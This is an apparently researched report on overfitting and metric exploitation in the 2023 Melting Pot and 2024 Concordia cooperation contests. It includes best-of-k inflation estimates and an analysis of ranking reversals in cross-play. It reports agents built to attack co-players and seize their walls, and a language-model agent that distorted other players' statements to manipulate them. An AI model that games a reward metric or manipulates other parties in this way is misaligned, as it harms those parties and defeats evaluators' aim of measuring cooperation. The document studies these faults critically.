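This explanation probably applies in part to cooperation contests, where one team's successive versions often behave alike. But a contest may also attract entries that have less in common, such as hand-written rules and trained neural networks.

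Similar agents can get very different scores if a co-player's behaviour depends on a threshold. In Clean Up, for example, the suspicious reciprocators wait for three cleaners before they help. Two versions of an agent might differ only in how soon they leave the orchard, but if only one version gets three cleaners to the river together, the reciprocators will help only in that game. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* leaves open whether its findings extend beyond image classification. Contest organisers could check by measuring how strongly different entries' scores are correlated across scenarios.

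### Many possible answers

Feldman and colleagues suggest that ImageNet is hard to overfit partly because each image has 1,000 possible labels. A random guess has a one in 1,000 chance of being right, so the score of a list of random guesses reveals very little about the answers. The researchers proved that an attack combining random guesses by a weighted vote can gain accuracy in proportion to √k/(m√n), where k is the number of submissions, m the number of labels and n the number of images. Their simulations suggest that such an attack needs disproportionately more submissions as the number of labels grows.

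In practice, researchers start with a good model, which rules out most labels for each image. Feldman and colleagues therefore suggest counting only the images that remain uncertain and the labels that are still plausible for them. Their most effective attack on ImageNet used only two labels per image, which removed most of the protection that many labels provide. CIFAR-10 has only ten labels and showed no more sign of overfitting than ImageNet. Many of the Kaggle contests with little overfitting had yes-or-no answers, so having many labels may help but can't be the main reason overfitting was small.

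It protects a cooperation contest even less. A wrong label normally scores nothing, however close it is to the right one, but an agent that nearly matches its co-players' behaviour may score almost as well as one that matches it exactly. Suppose a hidden turn-taker has a period between 100 and 300 steps, and an agent's score falls steadily as its own period moves away from the right value. If noise is small, a team can compare the scores for two periods, rule out part of the range and repeat, finding the best of the 201 values in about a dozen submissions. If only the exact value scored, as with a label, the team might need 200.

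### Ordinary analysts

The worst-case theory assumes that an entrant remembers every score and uses the information perfectly. Zrnic and Hardt (2019), in *Natural Analysts in Adaptive Data Analysis*, ask what happens if people are less efficient. They describe an analyst's knowledge after each score with two equations:

hₜ = ψₜ(hₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁) and qₜ = fₜ(hₜ)

Here hₜ is what the analyst knows at step t, aₜ₋₁ is the previous score, and qₜ is the next submission. The function ψₜ describes how the analyst learns from a score, and fₜ describes how the analyst decides what to try next.

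One kind of analyst gives more weight to recent scores. When two such analysts with different information receive the same score, the difference between them shrinks to at most λ times its previous size, where λ is less than 1. If λ is 0.9, the difference falls to at most a tenth of its original size after 22 scores. Because old information fades, the analyst behaves almost like someone who remembers only a fixed number of recent scores, which limits how many weak clues they can combine.

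For these analysts, Zrnic and Hardt prove that a suitable method of releasing scores keeps the error to about √(K·log t / n) after t submissions, ignoring constants and smaller factors. K depends on λ and is roughly log(1/(1 − λ)) / log(1/λ). It is 1 when λ is 0.5, about 22 when λ is 0.9 and about 460 when λ is 0.99. For a fixed λ, the error grows with the number of submissions no faster than it would if all the submissions were chosen in advance. Zrnic and Hardt prove a similar result for analysts who are strongly influenced by early scores and give less and less weight to new ones.

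These are mathematical results about possible analysts, and Zrnic and Hardt support them with examples rather than measurements of people. For instance, they show that some standard training methods fit their definitions, which may help explain why those methods overfit less than one would expect of adaptive methods.

Teams in a cooperation contest may not forget much. They can log every submission, and a team that keeps each change that raised its score carries the effect of old scores into every later version. Even if teams did forget, the theorem would guarantee little on a small test. With λ at 0.5, 20 submissions and 12 scenarios, the formula gives √(ln 20 / 12), or about 0.5, before multiplying by its constants.

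Recht and colleagues mention two more possible reasons. Researchers tend to build on methods that clearly beat the previous best and ignore the rest, which limits what they learn from the test, much as the Ladder does. Standard training methods may also produce a fairly narrow range of models, leaving few that could score well by chance. Both may be true of cooperation research too, but neither would remove the luck in a best score on a dozen scenarios. The image experiments provide little evidence for choosing between these explanations, and several may be true at once.

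### Scores that depend on the other players

A co-player may react to the agent being tested, so changing the agent can change how difficult the scenario is, whereas a picture of a frog has the same label whichever model classifies it. The mix of co-players can also change which agent is best, which makes a changed ranking harder to interpret than it was for ImageNet.

In the simple model of skill and difficulty, a more skilful classifier has a better chance on every image, so harder images leave the ranking unchanged. In cooperation tests, a different mix of scenarios can reverse the ranking even when no team has used feedback from a hidden test. Suppose that in Clean Up one agent usually eats and another usually cleans. With altruists who do the cleaning, the eater scores 0.9 and the cleaner 0.5. With free riders, the eater scores 0.3 and the cleaner 0.6. On a test with eight altruist scenarios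 and four free-rider ones, the eater wins by 0.70 to 0.53. On a new test with four altruist scenarios and eight free-rider ones, the cleaner wins by 0.57 to 0.50.

If entrants' agents also play one another, the test changes whenever someone joins or submits a new version. An agent that does well with weak partners may move up because more weak agents have entered. Hardt's essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems describes a similar problem in benchmarks that combine many language-model tasks into one ranking, where adding weak models can reorder the leaders.

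### Replicating a cooperation test

The closest equivalent to a new ImageNet test set would be a test with new co-players built by the same procedure as the old ones. The organisers would need a record of the rewards they used in training, the if-then scripts, the ranges for any thresholds and periods, and the rules for deciding which co-players to keep and how to combine them with focal agents.

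They would also have to decide which details to vary. Keeping a reciprocator's threshold of three cleaners would hide any fitting to that number, while choosing thresholds far outside the original range would create a distribution gap. A sensible compromise is to draw new values from the range the original recipe allowed. If that recipe allowed only one value, a replication could not reveal that an agent had been fitted to it.

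The organisers could then compare early and late submissions on the old and new scenarios, as they would with a sealed set. They should build the new co-players without looking at how the submissions perform with them. They should also run baseline agents that nobody tuned with leaderboard feedback, to check whether the new scenarios are harder overall.

The comparison can still mislead if harder co-players affect better agents differently, as the ImageNet example showed.

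The number of scenarios would still limit what organisers could learn. Suppose a team's versions are similar, so their scores vary independently between scenarios with a standard deviation of only 0.1 after allowing for each scenario's difficulty. With 12 old and 12 new scenarios, the difference between the team's improvements on the two sets has a standard error of about 0.06. The inflation of 0.05 calculated earlier for 20 such versions is smaller than that, so the comparison can't reliably detect it for one team. Averaging over 20 independent teams would reduce the standard error to 0.013, small enough to detect the inflation. If the teams' chance differences had a correlation of 0.3 because they had built similar agents, the standard error would fall only to about 0.03.

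Agents tested with new co-players would also still be playing on maps they had trained on, so the test would not show whether the results hold on other maps. Organisers could follow *ImageNot* more closely by choosing a new substrate and using each team's training method to train new agents from scratch, with the same amount of computing for each. Hand-written agents would be difficult to include, since someone would have to rewrite their rules for the new game.

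## The Melting Pot contest of 2023

In the 2023 Melting Pot contest, teams received scores on some of the hidden scenarios, changed their agents, and then apparently faced the same scenarios again in the final. This could have caused adaptive overfitting, but the published evidence mostly points to two other faults, with good evidence that teams exploited the scoring rule and weaker evidence that they fitted their agents to the public scenarios. Nobody appears to have published the comparison that would show whether feedback on hidden scenarios inflated the final scores.

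### Four games and three phases

The contest used four substrates, one of which was Clean Up. Qin, Deng and Deng (2024), whose team came second, describe the other three in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Toward Mixed-Motivation Collaboration*:

- In Allelopathic Harvest, 16 players plant and eat berries of three colours. The more common a colour is, the faster it ripens, but players differ in which colour they prefer.
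- In Prisoner's Dilemma in the Matrix: Arena, eight players collect tokens that stand for cooperating or defecting, then meet in pairs. Two cooperators earn 3 each and two defectors earn 1 each. If one cooperates and the other defects, the defector earns 5 and the cooperator nothing.
- In Territory: Rooms, nine players claim walls that pay rewards at random times. Players can destroy walls and can zap one another out of the game permanently, which frees the victim's walls for others to claim.

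Each team entered a separate population of agents for each game. Trivedi and colleagues report how the organisers scored them in three phases:

| Phase | Scenarios | Episodes of each | Teams | Teams above the best baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Development | 22 public | 4 | 73 | 8 |
| Practice, with feedback | 12 hidden | 20 | 23 | 8 |
| Final | 51 hidden | 80 | 23 | 8 |

Clean Up had nine public scenarios, Prisoner's Dilemma six, Territory four and Allelopathic Harvest three. The organisers averaged the scores within each game first, so one Harvest scenario counted as much as three Clean Up scenarios.

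AIcrowd's *MeltingPot Challenge 2023 Official Rules* confirm the limit of two submissions a day and ban multiple accounts. They describe only a development phase and a final test whose leaderboard would be hidden until the results were released. AIcrowd later announced a practice phase from 1 to 10 November, in which teams would also see a score on hidden scenarios. At two submissions a day, each team could make up to 20 submissions with this feedback, after as many as 124 in the development phase. A revised timeline on the same page kept submissions open until 18 November, so the limit was 36 if teams continued to receive scores on hidden scenarios until then.

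Each team could choose up to three submissions from either phase as its final entries. If a team did not choose, the organisers planned to use its three submissions with the highest public scores.

### What the feedback could have added

The 12 scenarios used for feedback appear to be among the 51 in the final. Trivedi and colleagues write that they drew three per game at random from the full set of 51, all of which they used in the final. During the contest, AIcrowd described the 12 as new validation scenarios from the same distribution as the final test, which could mean they were separate. The later account by Trivedi and colleagues is more specific and probably right.

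If it is, scores that teams had already used to improve their agents made up about a quarter of the final result. The table shows how much luck could then have added to a team's score. These figures are illustrations based on the earlier assumptions that a team's versions are equally good and that their scores vary independently between scenarios with a standard deviation of 0.3.

| How the team's score benefits from luck | Inflation on the 12 | Inflation on all 51 |
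|---|---|---|
| Best of 20 submissions, by total score | 0.16 | 0.04 |
| Best of 36 submissions, by total score | 0.18 | 0.04 |
| Best of 20 submissions, separately for each game | 0.32 | 0.08 |
| Best of three entries in the final | not applicable | 0.04 |

The first row multiplies the best-of-k inflation of 0.16 by 12/51. If some games had more hidden scenarios than others, averaging by game would give the 12 scenarios slightly more weight. The last row comes from the rule that only a team's best final entry counted. The standard error over 51 scenarios is 0.042, and the best of three draws is on average 0.85 standard errors too high.

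A team that sent its three highest-scoring submissions to the final would benefit from both kinds of luck. By a rough calculation, its final score would be about 0.06 too high. This is a little less than the sum of the two effects, because its second and third choices would have had less luck on the 12 scenarios than its first.

The third row may be more realistic. Trivedi and colleagues report that the leaderboard showed scores at different levels of detail, and Qin and colleagues mention that their team once ranked first in Clean Up. Since teams entered separate agents for each game, a team that saw a score for each game could combine its best Clean Up agents with its best Territory agents.

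Deliberate tuning to the 12 scenarios could have raised a team's final score more than luck could, but the other 39 scenarios would have limited the effect. A team that improved only on the 12 would have had to raise its score on them by more than 0.4 to gain 0.1 in the final.

For comparison, *Beyond the high score* analyses 26 final entries, whose average scores had a standard deviation of about 0.33. Inflation of 0.06 could have changed the order of two teams with similar scores but would explain little of the difference between strong and weak entries.

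### Eight teams above the best baseline

Eight teams beat the best baseline in every phase, and that baseline was demanding. AIcrowd's *Evaluation Score Update* explains that the leaderboard at first gave a score of 1 to the "exploiter", an agent trained on the test scenario itself. The organisers corrected this during the contest so that 1 stood for the best baseline of any kind, but in most scenarios this made no difference because the exploiter was already the best baseline.

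If agents had worked only in the public scenarios, fewer teams should have passed the baseline on the hidden ones. The count stayed at eight, which is weak evidence against a collapse in scores. It is weak because Trivedi and colleagues do not state whether the same eight teams passed each time, and because a team whose score fell from 1.5 to 1.1 would still count as passing.

The hidden scenarios also resembled the public ones by design. The organisers drew them from the same classes but varied features such as the number of focal agents and the mix of co-players. The co-players were either identical to those in the earlier Melting Pot papers or produced by the same process. An agent fitted to a public reciprocator might therefore have met the same reciprocator in a hidden scenario and kept its advantage. The organisers later suspected that the final scenarios might have been too similar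 to the public ones to expose this kind of overfitting.

The final set also contained two mistakes. Google DeepMind's *Releases*, the release notes for the Melting Pot software, records that one Clean Up scenario used the wrong co-player and one Territory scenario was an exact copy of another. The final set therefore had at most 50 different scenarios.

Trivedi and colleagues report that the 95% confidence intervals of the leading teams hardly overlapped, and conclude that the teams' results differed significantly. They do not state whether the intervals cover only variation between episodes or also variation between scenarios. With the earlier standard deviations (0.4 within scenarios and 0.3 between them), the final's intervals would be about ±0.01 if they cover only episodes and ±0.08 if they also cover the choice of scenarios. Only the wider interval indicates how well the result would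 hold with other co-players.

To check the ranking, the organisers also averaged the scores without the highest and lowest quarter of episodes. The order of the teams stayed the same, but their scores were much closer together, so extreme episodes accounted for part of the leaders' advantage. This check also concerns episodes, and does not show how the ranking would change with different scenarios.

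### A winner written by hand

The winning team, Marlshmallows, wrote a set of rules for each game instead of training its agents. In Clean Up, its agents first walk to the west wall and line up. At step 35, the two nearest the water become cleaners and the others harvest apples. A cleaner goes to the orchard if, in the last 20 steps, it has seen no dirt or has seen enough other players in the water (two for one cleaner, three for the other). It goes back to cleaning when it has seen no apples for three steps.

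The scenarios were meant to reward some of this behavior. When altruists are cleaning, these agents leave the cleaning to them and eat. The two cleaners keep working when free riders don't clean.

Trivedi and colleagues attribute much of the winner's success to repeated refinement. The developers watched how their rules performed in various scenarios, found the weak points and made targeted changes. If they ran the public scenarios on their own computers, they may have fitted their rules to those scenarios. If they watched scores from the 12 hidden scenarios, they may have overfitted adaptively. They may also just have fixed faults that would have hurt their agents with any co-players. Numbers such as 35 steps or three other players are easy to tune to particular co-players, but Trivedi and colleagues do not explain how the team chose them.

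Another team's experience suggests that agents that learned by trial and error were harder to fit to the public co-players. MeltingTeam added the co-players from the public scenarios to its training, which the rules allowed. This slowed training without helping much, and the team trained its final agents without them.

### Attacking the co-players

The contest's organisers wanted agents that achieve their goals in ways that also benefit the group. They defined the group's welfare as the total reward of all the players, but ranked teams only by the rewards of their focal agents. They relied on the choice of scenarios to connect focal agents' rewards to the group's welfare. The Cooperative AI Foundation, one of the organisers, described the scenarios in its announcement, *Cooperative AI Contest*, as settings where agents must cooperate to earn a high return.

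In Territory: Rooms, this assumption failed. Trivedi and colleagues describe the methods of five leading teams in detail, and all five made their agents aggressive in this game. Team Tess-v1, for example, gave its agents a training reward of 1 for killing another agent and 0.75 for capturing a wall. MeltingTeam also rewarded zapping. Marlshmallows' agents used a prearranged signal to identify their own copies, then hunted co-players they could reach.

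Teams had little reason to do otherwise in the public scenarios. In two of the four Territory scenarios, the co-players did nothing, so taking their walls carried no risk of retaliation. In the other two, the co-players were aggressors, and attacking them was a form of defence. None of the four included a peaceful neighbour who would respond if attacked.

A hypothetical case shows why the score rewarded removing co-players and taking their walls, and why replacing it with total welfare might not have helped. Suppose two focal agents and one co-player each earn 20 from their walls. If the focal agents remove the co-player and divide its walls between them, they earn 30 each, and the focal score rises from 20 to 30. The total stays at 60, because a wall yields the same reward whoever owns it. The harm shows up only in the co-player's return, which falls from 20 to 0.

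Across the contest, teams with high focal returns often left their co-players with low returns, especially when the teams had written their agents by hand. Low co-player returns alone do not prove exploitation, but the organisers also watched videos of the agents, and the teams' own descriptions show that the aggression was intentional. Metric exploitation is therefore the best supported of the three faults.

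Other cases are harder to classify. In one Clean Up scenario, the co-players start cleaning once a focal agent does. Some focal agents learned which players were their own copies, cleaned just long enough to get the co-players to start, and then only ate. The co-players still cleaned the river, and Trivedi and colleagues say that the outcome was not necessarily antisocial.

The organisers expected teams to train their agents by reinforcement learning, and assumed that such agents would not exploit the difference between focal agents and co-players. They did not account for people writing rules to exploit it. The organisers call the result overfitting to the focal objective in their report, but under the definitions used here it is metric exploitation.

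### Strong in some games, weak in others

The top two teams did very well in a few games and badly in the rest. Among eight entries the organisers profiled, the winning entry was the weakest in Prisoner's Dilemma, while a low-ranked entry was the strongest in Allelopathic Harvest. Trivedi and colleagues suggest that the leading teams had probably overfitted their training to certain games.

The second-placed team, Qin and colleagues, give a simpler explanation for their poor result in Allelopathic Harvest. They had swapped the codes for red and blue berries, and found the error only on the last day of the contest.

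Whatever the cause, a team could win this way because scores had no upper limit. Suppose one entry scores 2.4, 1.9, 0.4 and 0.3 in the four games, and another scores 1.2 in all of them. The first wins with an average of 1.25 to 1.20, although it is well below the best baseline in two games. The organisers later thought that ranking teams on each game separately would have prevented this. That change would reward breadth but would not address aggression within a game.

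### Profiles of the entries' abilities

*Beyond the high score* examines whether the leading entries were good at cooperating or at something else. It uses the organisers' labels, which mark whether each of the 51 final scenarios involves each of 16 demands, such as reciprocity, forgiveness and following a convention. The researchers narrowed these to seven by dropping three labels that duplicated others and six that were not associated with lower scores, since they reasoned that a real demand should make a scenario harder.

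For each entry, they fitted a model in which the expected score is a product of seven factors, one for each demand:

expected score = f₁ × f₂ × … × f₇

If a scenario makes demand j, fⱼ is the entry's ability to meet it; otherwise, fⱼ is the entry's "base chance", which is the same for all absent demands. All the numbers lie between 0 and 1, and the researchers rescaled the contest scores to the same range.

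The winning team's best entry had an estimated base chance of 0.84, with estimated abilities of 0.97 for visiting an established population and only 0.42 for reciprocity. In a scenario with none of the seven demands, its expected score is the base chance raised to the seventh power, or about 0.29. If reciprocity is the scenario's only demand, the expected score falls to 0.14. Some lower-scoring entries had higher estimates for reciprocity and for following conventions.

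Higher-scoring entries tended to have higher base chances, so they did best where the seven demands were absent. The same pattern appeared in several entries that had learned by trial and error and in the hand-coded winner. The researchers think it plausible that leading teams gained much of their advantage in scenarios that did not reward cooperation.

The model's structure partly produces this pattern. A scenario with one demand has one ability factor and six base-chance factors, and many of the demands occur in only a few scenarios. An entry that scores well overall will therefore almost always get a high base chance, whether or not it cooperates well. A scenario with none of the seven demands may still need cooperation, because the six dropped labels also described cooperative behaviour. The model also doesn't include which game a scenario belongs to, so an entry that was just very good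 at one game could look like one that avoids cooperation.

The model's accuracy is also less clear than it first seems, because the same scenario could appear in both the fitting and test data. The researchers averaged each entry's scores over blocks of five episodes, which gave 816 data points for most entries and 16 for each scenario. They then fitted the model to 80% of the data and tested it on the rest. A good result shows that the model can predict further episodes of a scenario it was fitted to, which is much easier than predicting a new scenario. Even so, it predicted several entries' scores poorly, and the researchers interpreted the results only for entries where it explained more than a quarter of the variation in scores.

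An earlier version of the analysis, in the report by Trivedi and colleagues, comes closer to a test on new scenarios. It used one average for each scenario, and its model included the game as well as four of the demands. For the winner, always predicting the entry's average gave a mean squared error of 0.048, and the model reduced this to 0.032. For another entry, the model did not reduce the error. Each test used only about five scenarios and was repeated three times with different splits, so these figures are rough.

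The profiles fit the evidence from the videos and suggest that a high score in this contest was a poor guide to how cooperative an entry was. They can't show how the entries came to be that way, because metric exploitation, fitting to the public scenarios and skill at one game could all produce a high base chance.

### The missing comparison

Checking whether the practice phase inflated the final scores would require comparing each entry's results on the 12 scenarios that gave feedback with its results on the other 39. Neither Trivedi and colleagues nor *Beyond the high score* reports this comparison or identifies the 12 scenarios.

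It would probably take little work, since other people could do the rest if the organisers named the 12 scenarios. Google DeepMind released the contest's results in July 2024, and the data behind the profiles, which were analysed scenario by scenario, are also public.

The contest may also have had enough teams to give a useful answer. With the same standard deviation of 0.3, the gap between one entry's averages on the 12 and the 39 would have a standard error of about 0.10. Averaging over 23 independent teams would reduce the standard error to 0.02. If the teams' chance gaps had a correlation of 0.3, it would be about 0.06. An average gap of 0.16, the inflation from the best of 20 versions, would still stand out.

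The real gap could be smaller, because some teams probably made fewer than 20 submissions and some may have chosen their final entries by their public scores. It could be larger if teams tuned their agents to the 12.

The 12 scenarios may also have been easier than the 39 by chance, which would produce a gap without any overfitting. Comparing early and late submissions would again help to separate the two causes. Some final entries may date from before 1 November, when teams had no feedback from hidden scenarios, and these could serve as the early group. The comparison should exclude the duplicate Territory scenario, because one copy may be among the 12 and the other among the 39.

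## The Concordia contest of 2024

The organisers of the 2024 Concordia contest released no scores on the hidden scenarios during development, so teams couldn't use the leaderboard to tune their agents to those scenarios. Still, several teams reported that their agents scored much lower in the final evaluation than in development. Overfitting to the public scenarios may explain part of the drop, but the published results don't show how much. The ranking also changed when the leading agents interacted with one another, which can happen without overfitting.

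### Different programs around one language model

Concordia is open-source software for simulations that resemble tabletop role-playing games. An agent reads a description of its situation and writes what it wants to say or do. A language model acts as game master, deciding what happens next and describing the result to the players.

Every entry ran on the same language model, Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters. Entrants wrote the scaffold, the program around the model that controls its input. A scaffold might store earlier conversations, calculate payoffs, or have the model list the other players' aims before it chooses an action. Smith and colleagues explain that fixing the model kept richer teams from winning by paying for a better one. The organisers also limited the number of calls to the model at each step, and gave each character a life history that entrants couldn't see in advance.

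The contest had five substrates:

- In Pub Coordination, friends choose where to meet. Each has a favourite pub, and some pubs close unexpectedly.
- In Haggling, merchants bargain over the price of fruit.
- In State Formation, the elders of two villages negotiate an alliance against raiders while keeping the support of influential villagers.
- In Labor Collective Action, workers decide each day whether to strike for higher pay or earn that day's wage.
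- In Reality Show, contestants play the Prisoner's Dilemma and similar games, and can talk before each one.

The organisers turned these into scenarios by varying the time, the place, the number of players and the co-players. They used both resident and visitor modes.

### Feedback on public scenarios only

Development ran from 15 September to 15 November 2024, about two weeks longer than the Cooperative AI Foundation had first announced. Each team could submit an agent once every 24 hours and received an automatic score on public scenarios, so it could collect about 60 scores. The organisers then tested the final agents on 14 held-out scenarios. The five best agents and one baseline then played with one another in a cross-play final.

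| | Melting Pot, 2023 | Concordia, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Scored submissions | two a day | one a day |
| Feedback on hidden scenarios | 12 scenarios, near the end | none during development |
| Final test | 51 hidden scenarios, apparently including the 12 | 14 held-out scenarios, then cross-play |
| Co-players in the final test | supplied by the organisers | supplied by the organisers, then other leading entries |

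A Concordia team that chose the best of 60 versions would have had a development score inflated by luck. That luck would not have carried over to the final test, though it could in the Melting Pot contest.

One possible exception is that teams could have had a few days of feedback on the held-out scenarios. Under the published rules, entrants would receive their evaluation scores after submitting, and final submissions stayed open until 19 November. The rules don't specify whether a team could submit again after seeing its score.

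The held-out scenarios were also less new than the announcements suggested. CBMM's *The Concordia Contest at NeurIPS 2024* (2024), an announcement from a research centre at MIT, promised a test on social situations that entrants had not seen during development. The settings and co-players were new, but both phases used the same five substrates, so a scaffold with special instructions for haggling could have done well in both. The effective sample size is also smaller because scenarios share substrates. If results within a substrate had a correlation of 0.5, the 14 scenarios would provide about as much information as seven independent ones.

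### Results on the held-out scenarios

The contest drew 197 participants, who made 878 submission attempts, and 25 teams entered a final agent. Even if those 25 teams made all the attempts, they averaged about 35 each, well below the limit.

Smith and colleagues rescaled the scores so that 0 was the lowest possible result in each scenario and 1 the highest. The average was 0.426. In several scenarios the agents averaged more than 0.5, and in one they came close to 0.9. Scenarios were harder when they required persuasion, negotiation, coordination, following conventions or discouraging antisocial behaviour. Each of these requirements lowered the average agent's expected score by 10 to 20 percentage points. Gemma 2 is far weaker than today's leading models, so these figures are not a guide to what language models can do now.

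The reported standard error of the average is 0.005, which can't include variation from the organisers' choice of scenarios. The one scenario near 0.9 alone makes the standard error across the 14 equally weighted scenarios at least 0.035.

The main baseline was the "rational agent", a ready-made agent that the organisers ran for comparison. According to the Cooperative AI Foundation's March 2025 summary, *Concordia Contest*, 15 of the 25 entries did better than the best baseline. Smith and colleagues then compared each entry with the rational agent in a statistical model that allowed for the difficulty of each scenario. Only five entries were clearly better, and most were about as good or clearly worse.

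Five entries clearly above the baseline is more than luck alone would normally produce. If all 25 entries had been only as good as the baseline, 95% intervals would on average put fewer than one of them clearly above it. But the model, as Smith and colleagues describe it, has no term for how well a particular agent happens to suit a particular scenario, and with only 14 scenarios this luck matters a great deal. If these scenarios happened to suit the baseline rational agent badly, all 25 comparisons would make the entrants look better than they are.

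### Why scores fell after development

Smith and colleagues list the fall in scores from development to evaluation as a limitation, because the evaluation scores may reflect overfitting to particular scenarios rather than a basic limit on how well language models can cooperate. They don't publish the development scores, so nobody else can tell how many agents' scores fell or by how much.

Harder scenarios are one alternative explanation. The organisers added some uncooperative co-players and may also have changed the mix of demands. Judging by the figures above, if half of the held-out scenarios had a demand absent from their public counterparts, the average would fall by 5 to 10 points without any overfitting.

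The organisers also changed the evaluation model during the contest, and participants complained that this had disrupted their baselines. Smith and colleagues don't give the date of the change or the size of its effect. A team that compared its final result with a score from before the change would have been comparing scores from two different tests.

Noise almost certainly contributed. Teams described the leaderboard as volatile, and several stopped chasing occasional high scores and aimed for consistency. If a team made 35 equally good submissions and each score had a standard error of 0.05, the best score would be about 0.1 too high by the best-of-k formula. A fall of that size in the final evaluation would therefore be unsurprising.

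Fitting to the public scenarios is still plausible, since the daily limit didn't apply to tests on a team's own computers.

A rerun could separate some of these causes. The organisers released the agents' code and the contest's version of Concordia, so anyone with access to Gemma 2 could run all 25 agents and the rational agent several times on both the public and the held-out scenarios. If an entry scored 0.60 on the public scenarios and 0.43 on the held-out ones, while the rational agent fell from 0.50 to 0.40, harder scenarios could reasonably explain 0.10 of the entry's fall. That would leave 0.07 for fitting and chance in the choice of scenarios. Averaging over many entries and testing earlier versions of each agent would help separate these two.

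### How teams used the leaderboard

Twenty of the teams that submitted final agents answered a survey after the contest. All 20 had studied logs or replays of their agents' behaviour, and 16 had used official submissions to find problems. Fourteen felt they had too little computing power, which limited their testing and made it harder to build their own leaderboards. These teams may have depended more on the official scores.

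Many teams submitted new builds often to compare versions. The names of some final entries, such as fluffyagent_v16, code_agent_v7_35 and SFC_test36, suggest how many versions there had been. More versions did not guarantee a better result. On the held-out scenarios, fluffyagent_v16 came second and SFC_test36 came 25th of 26, including the baseline.

Teams also watched the agents at the top of the leaderboard, tried to work out their tactics from their names, and changed their own agents to follow the trends. A few teams disguised their agents' names to make this harder. Two of the final entries had "loss aversion" in their names, meaning that they gave extra weight to avoiding losses. One came fifth on the held-out scenarios, and the other came 18th, just below the rational agent. It's unclear from the names alone whether one team copied the other or both had the idea independently.

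This kind of learning makes a limit on submissions less effective, because a team can benefit from other teams' scores. If an agent tops the leaderboard because it suits the public scenarios, other teams may copy the feature responsible and fit those scenarios too, using few submissions of their own. But teams may also copy a method that works well with any co-players.

The survey contains a little evidence that experimenting really improved agents. Teams that tried other core ideas before settling on one finished at an average rank of 10.4, compared with 22.0 for the rest. If experiments had only fitted agents to the public scenarios, they should not have helped in the final evaluation. But more capable teams may have tried more ideas, and some of these groups must have been small.

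Not every team aimed to cooperate. One team described its agent as adversarial. The agent altered other players' statements and repeated them to manipulate their reasoning. Two other teams tried to detect copies of their own agents. The organisers had designed most scenarios so that an agent needed to cooperate to score well, but Smith and colleagues acknowledge that the test scenarios also offered chances to exploit co-players who behaved irrationally.

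### A different winner in cross-play

The leader on the held-out scenarios, in2ai_megamind, came last in the final by Elo, the organisers' main measure, and taehun_cgcal rose from fourth to first. Elo is a rating system from chess in which the difference between two ratings predicts how often one player will beat the other. The organisers also ranked the finalists by three voting rules, which combine pairwise comparisons in other ways, and all three gave the same order.

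| Agent | Held-out Elo | Held-out rank | Cross-play Elo | Cross-play rank by Elo | Cross-play rank by voting rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| in2ai_megamind | 1588 | 1 | 1433 | 6 | 4 |
| fluffyagent_v16 | 1577 | 2 | 1538 | 2 | 2 |
| super_agent | 1566 | 3 | 1476 | 4 | 5 |
| taehun_cgcal | 1564 | 4 | 1561 | 1 | 1 |
| hgyun_loss_aversion | 1562 | 5 | 1533 | 3 | 3 |
| rational_agent (baseline) | 1477 | 16 | 1459 | 5 | 6 |

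The reversal is smaller than it looks from the Elo ranks. On the usual Elo scale, megamind's 24-point lead over taehun_cgcal on the held-out scenarios means it would win about 53% of their comparisons. In cross-play, megamind was 26 points behind the rational agent, which is also close to even, and the voting rules put megamind ahead of both the baseline and super_agent. The result at the top is firmer, because taehun_cgcal won the final by every method, and its 128-point lead over megamind corresponds to winning about 68% of comparisons.

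Megamind also came first, joint first or second on the held-out scenarios under all five ranking methods that the organisers tried, while taehun_cgcal ranged from second to 13th. But all five methods used the same 14 scenarios, so megamind may still have been lucky in which ones the organisers chose.

The earlier example of an eater and a cleaner in Clean Up showed that a change of co-players can reverse a ranking even if nobody has used any feedback. Something similar may have happened in the Concordia final. Megamind chose among several "expert" personalities to counter its opponents, while taehun_cgcal looked for common ground with the other agents but still pursued its own profit. The second approach may work better among strong agents, though no published experiment has tested this.

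Teams received no feedback on the held-out scenarios during development, so overfitting to such feedback is an unlikely explanation. Agents may still have been fitted to the public scenarios. The same organisers designed the public and the held-out co-players, so an agent that had learned to handle the organisers' style might have done well with both and then struggled with other teams' agents. Comparing early and late versions of megamind in both tests would help check this.

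### Later contests

No one appears to have rerun the Concordia contest or held a second one. The Cooperative AI Foundation's list of posts up to September 2026 includes version 2.0 of the Concordia software, released in August 2025, but no new contest. Other organisers have run related contests.

*MINDGAMES* describes a 2025 contest in which some teams inflated their ratings on the open ladder by repeatedly beating weak baseline agents that were always available. For the final stage, the organisers matched entrants mainly with one another and fixed the baselines' ratings.

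In2AI, which built megamind, won the track that combined three games, both among small open models and in the division without a size limit. These wins show that the team could build agents that did well against other entrants, but they don't explain megamind's result in the Concordia final, because the team used a new agent.

The division without a size limit also shows how several submissions can affect a close result. Teams there submitted to a live system over two weekends, and the published top-ten lists for the three games include 12 variants of In2AI's agent, though some played too few games to qualify. The winning variant had an average rating of 38.0, against 37.1 for the best agent from the next team. That lead is smaller than its standard error, which is roughly 1.2 based on the uncertainties in the published ratings. With even five equally good variants, each with a rating error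 of 1 point, the highest rating would be about 1.2 points too high. The runner-up also entered more than one variant. Among small models, In2AI won with a single agent by 7.4 points, which luck of this kind can't explain.

A contest in August 2026 had a similar rule, ranking each account by its best agent. IAB Workshop's *The GLEE Competition* describes the contest's live standings for agents and people in bargaining, negotiation and persuasion games. If an account can enter several agents, each extra agent gives it another chance to rank higher by luck.

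The Cooperative AI Foundation's July 2026 post *Cooperative AI Competitions Without Spiteful Incentives* discusses what to reward in contests where every entry plays every other. If only the ranking matters, a team can gain by lowering its rivals' scores as well as by raising its own, which is a poor incentive in a contest about cooperation.

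## Experiments and tournaments on fitting to particular co-players

In a multi-agent test, an agent can adapt to its particular partners as well as to the task. This may be why the order of the leading agents changed in the Concordia final, but those agents differed in too many ways to tell. Controlled experiments isolate the effect by keeping the game and training method the same and changing only who plays with whom. Changing partners in this way lowers scores by anywhere from almost nothing to about nine tenths.

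### Swapping separately trained partners

Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, trained pairs of agents in small grid worlds. They repeated each training run several times and changed only the random seed, the number that fixes every chance event in a run. They then paired player 1 from one run with player 2 from another. If D is the average reward of pairs that trained together and O is the average for swapped pairs, then

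proportional loss = (D − O) / D

In laser tag, an agent earns a point by hitting the other twice with a beam. In gathering, agents collect apples. In pathfind, both agents earn a point once both reach their destinations.

| Game | Trained together | Swapped | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laser tag, smallest map | 30.44 | 20.03 | 34% |
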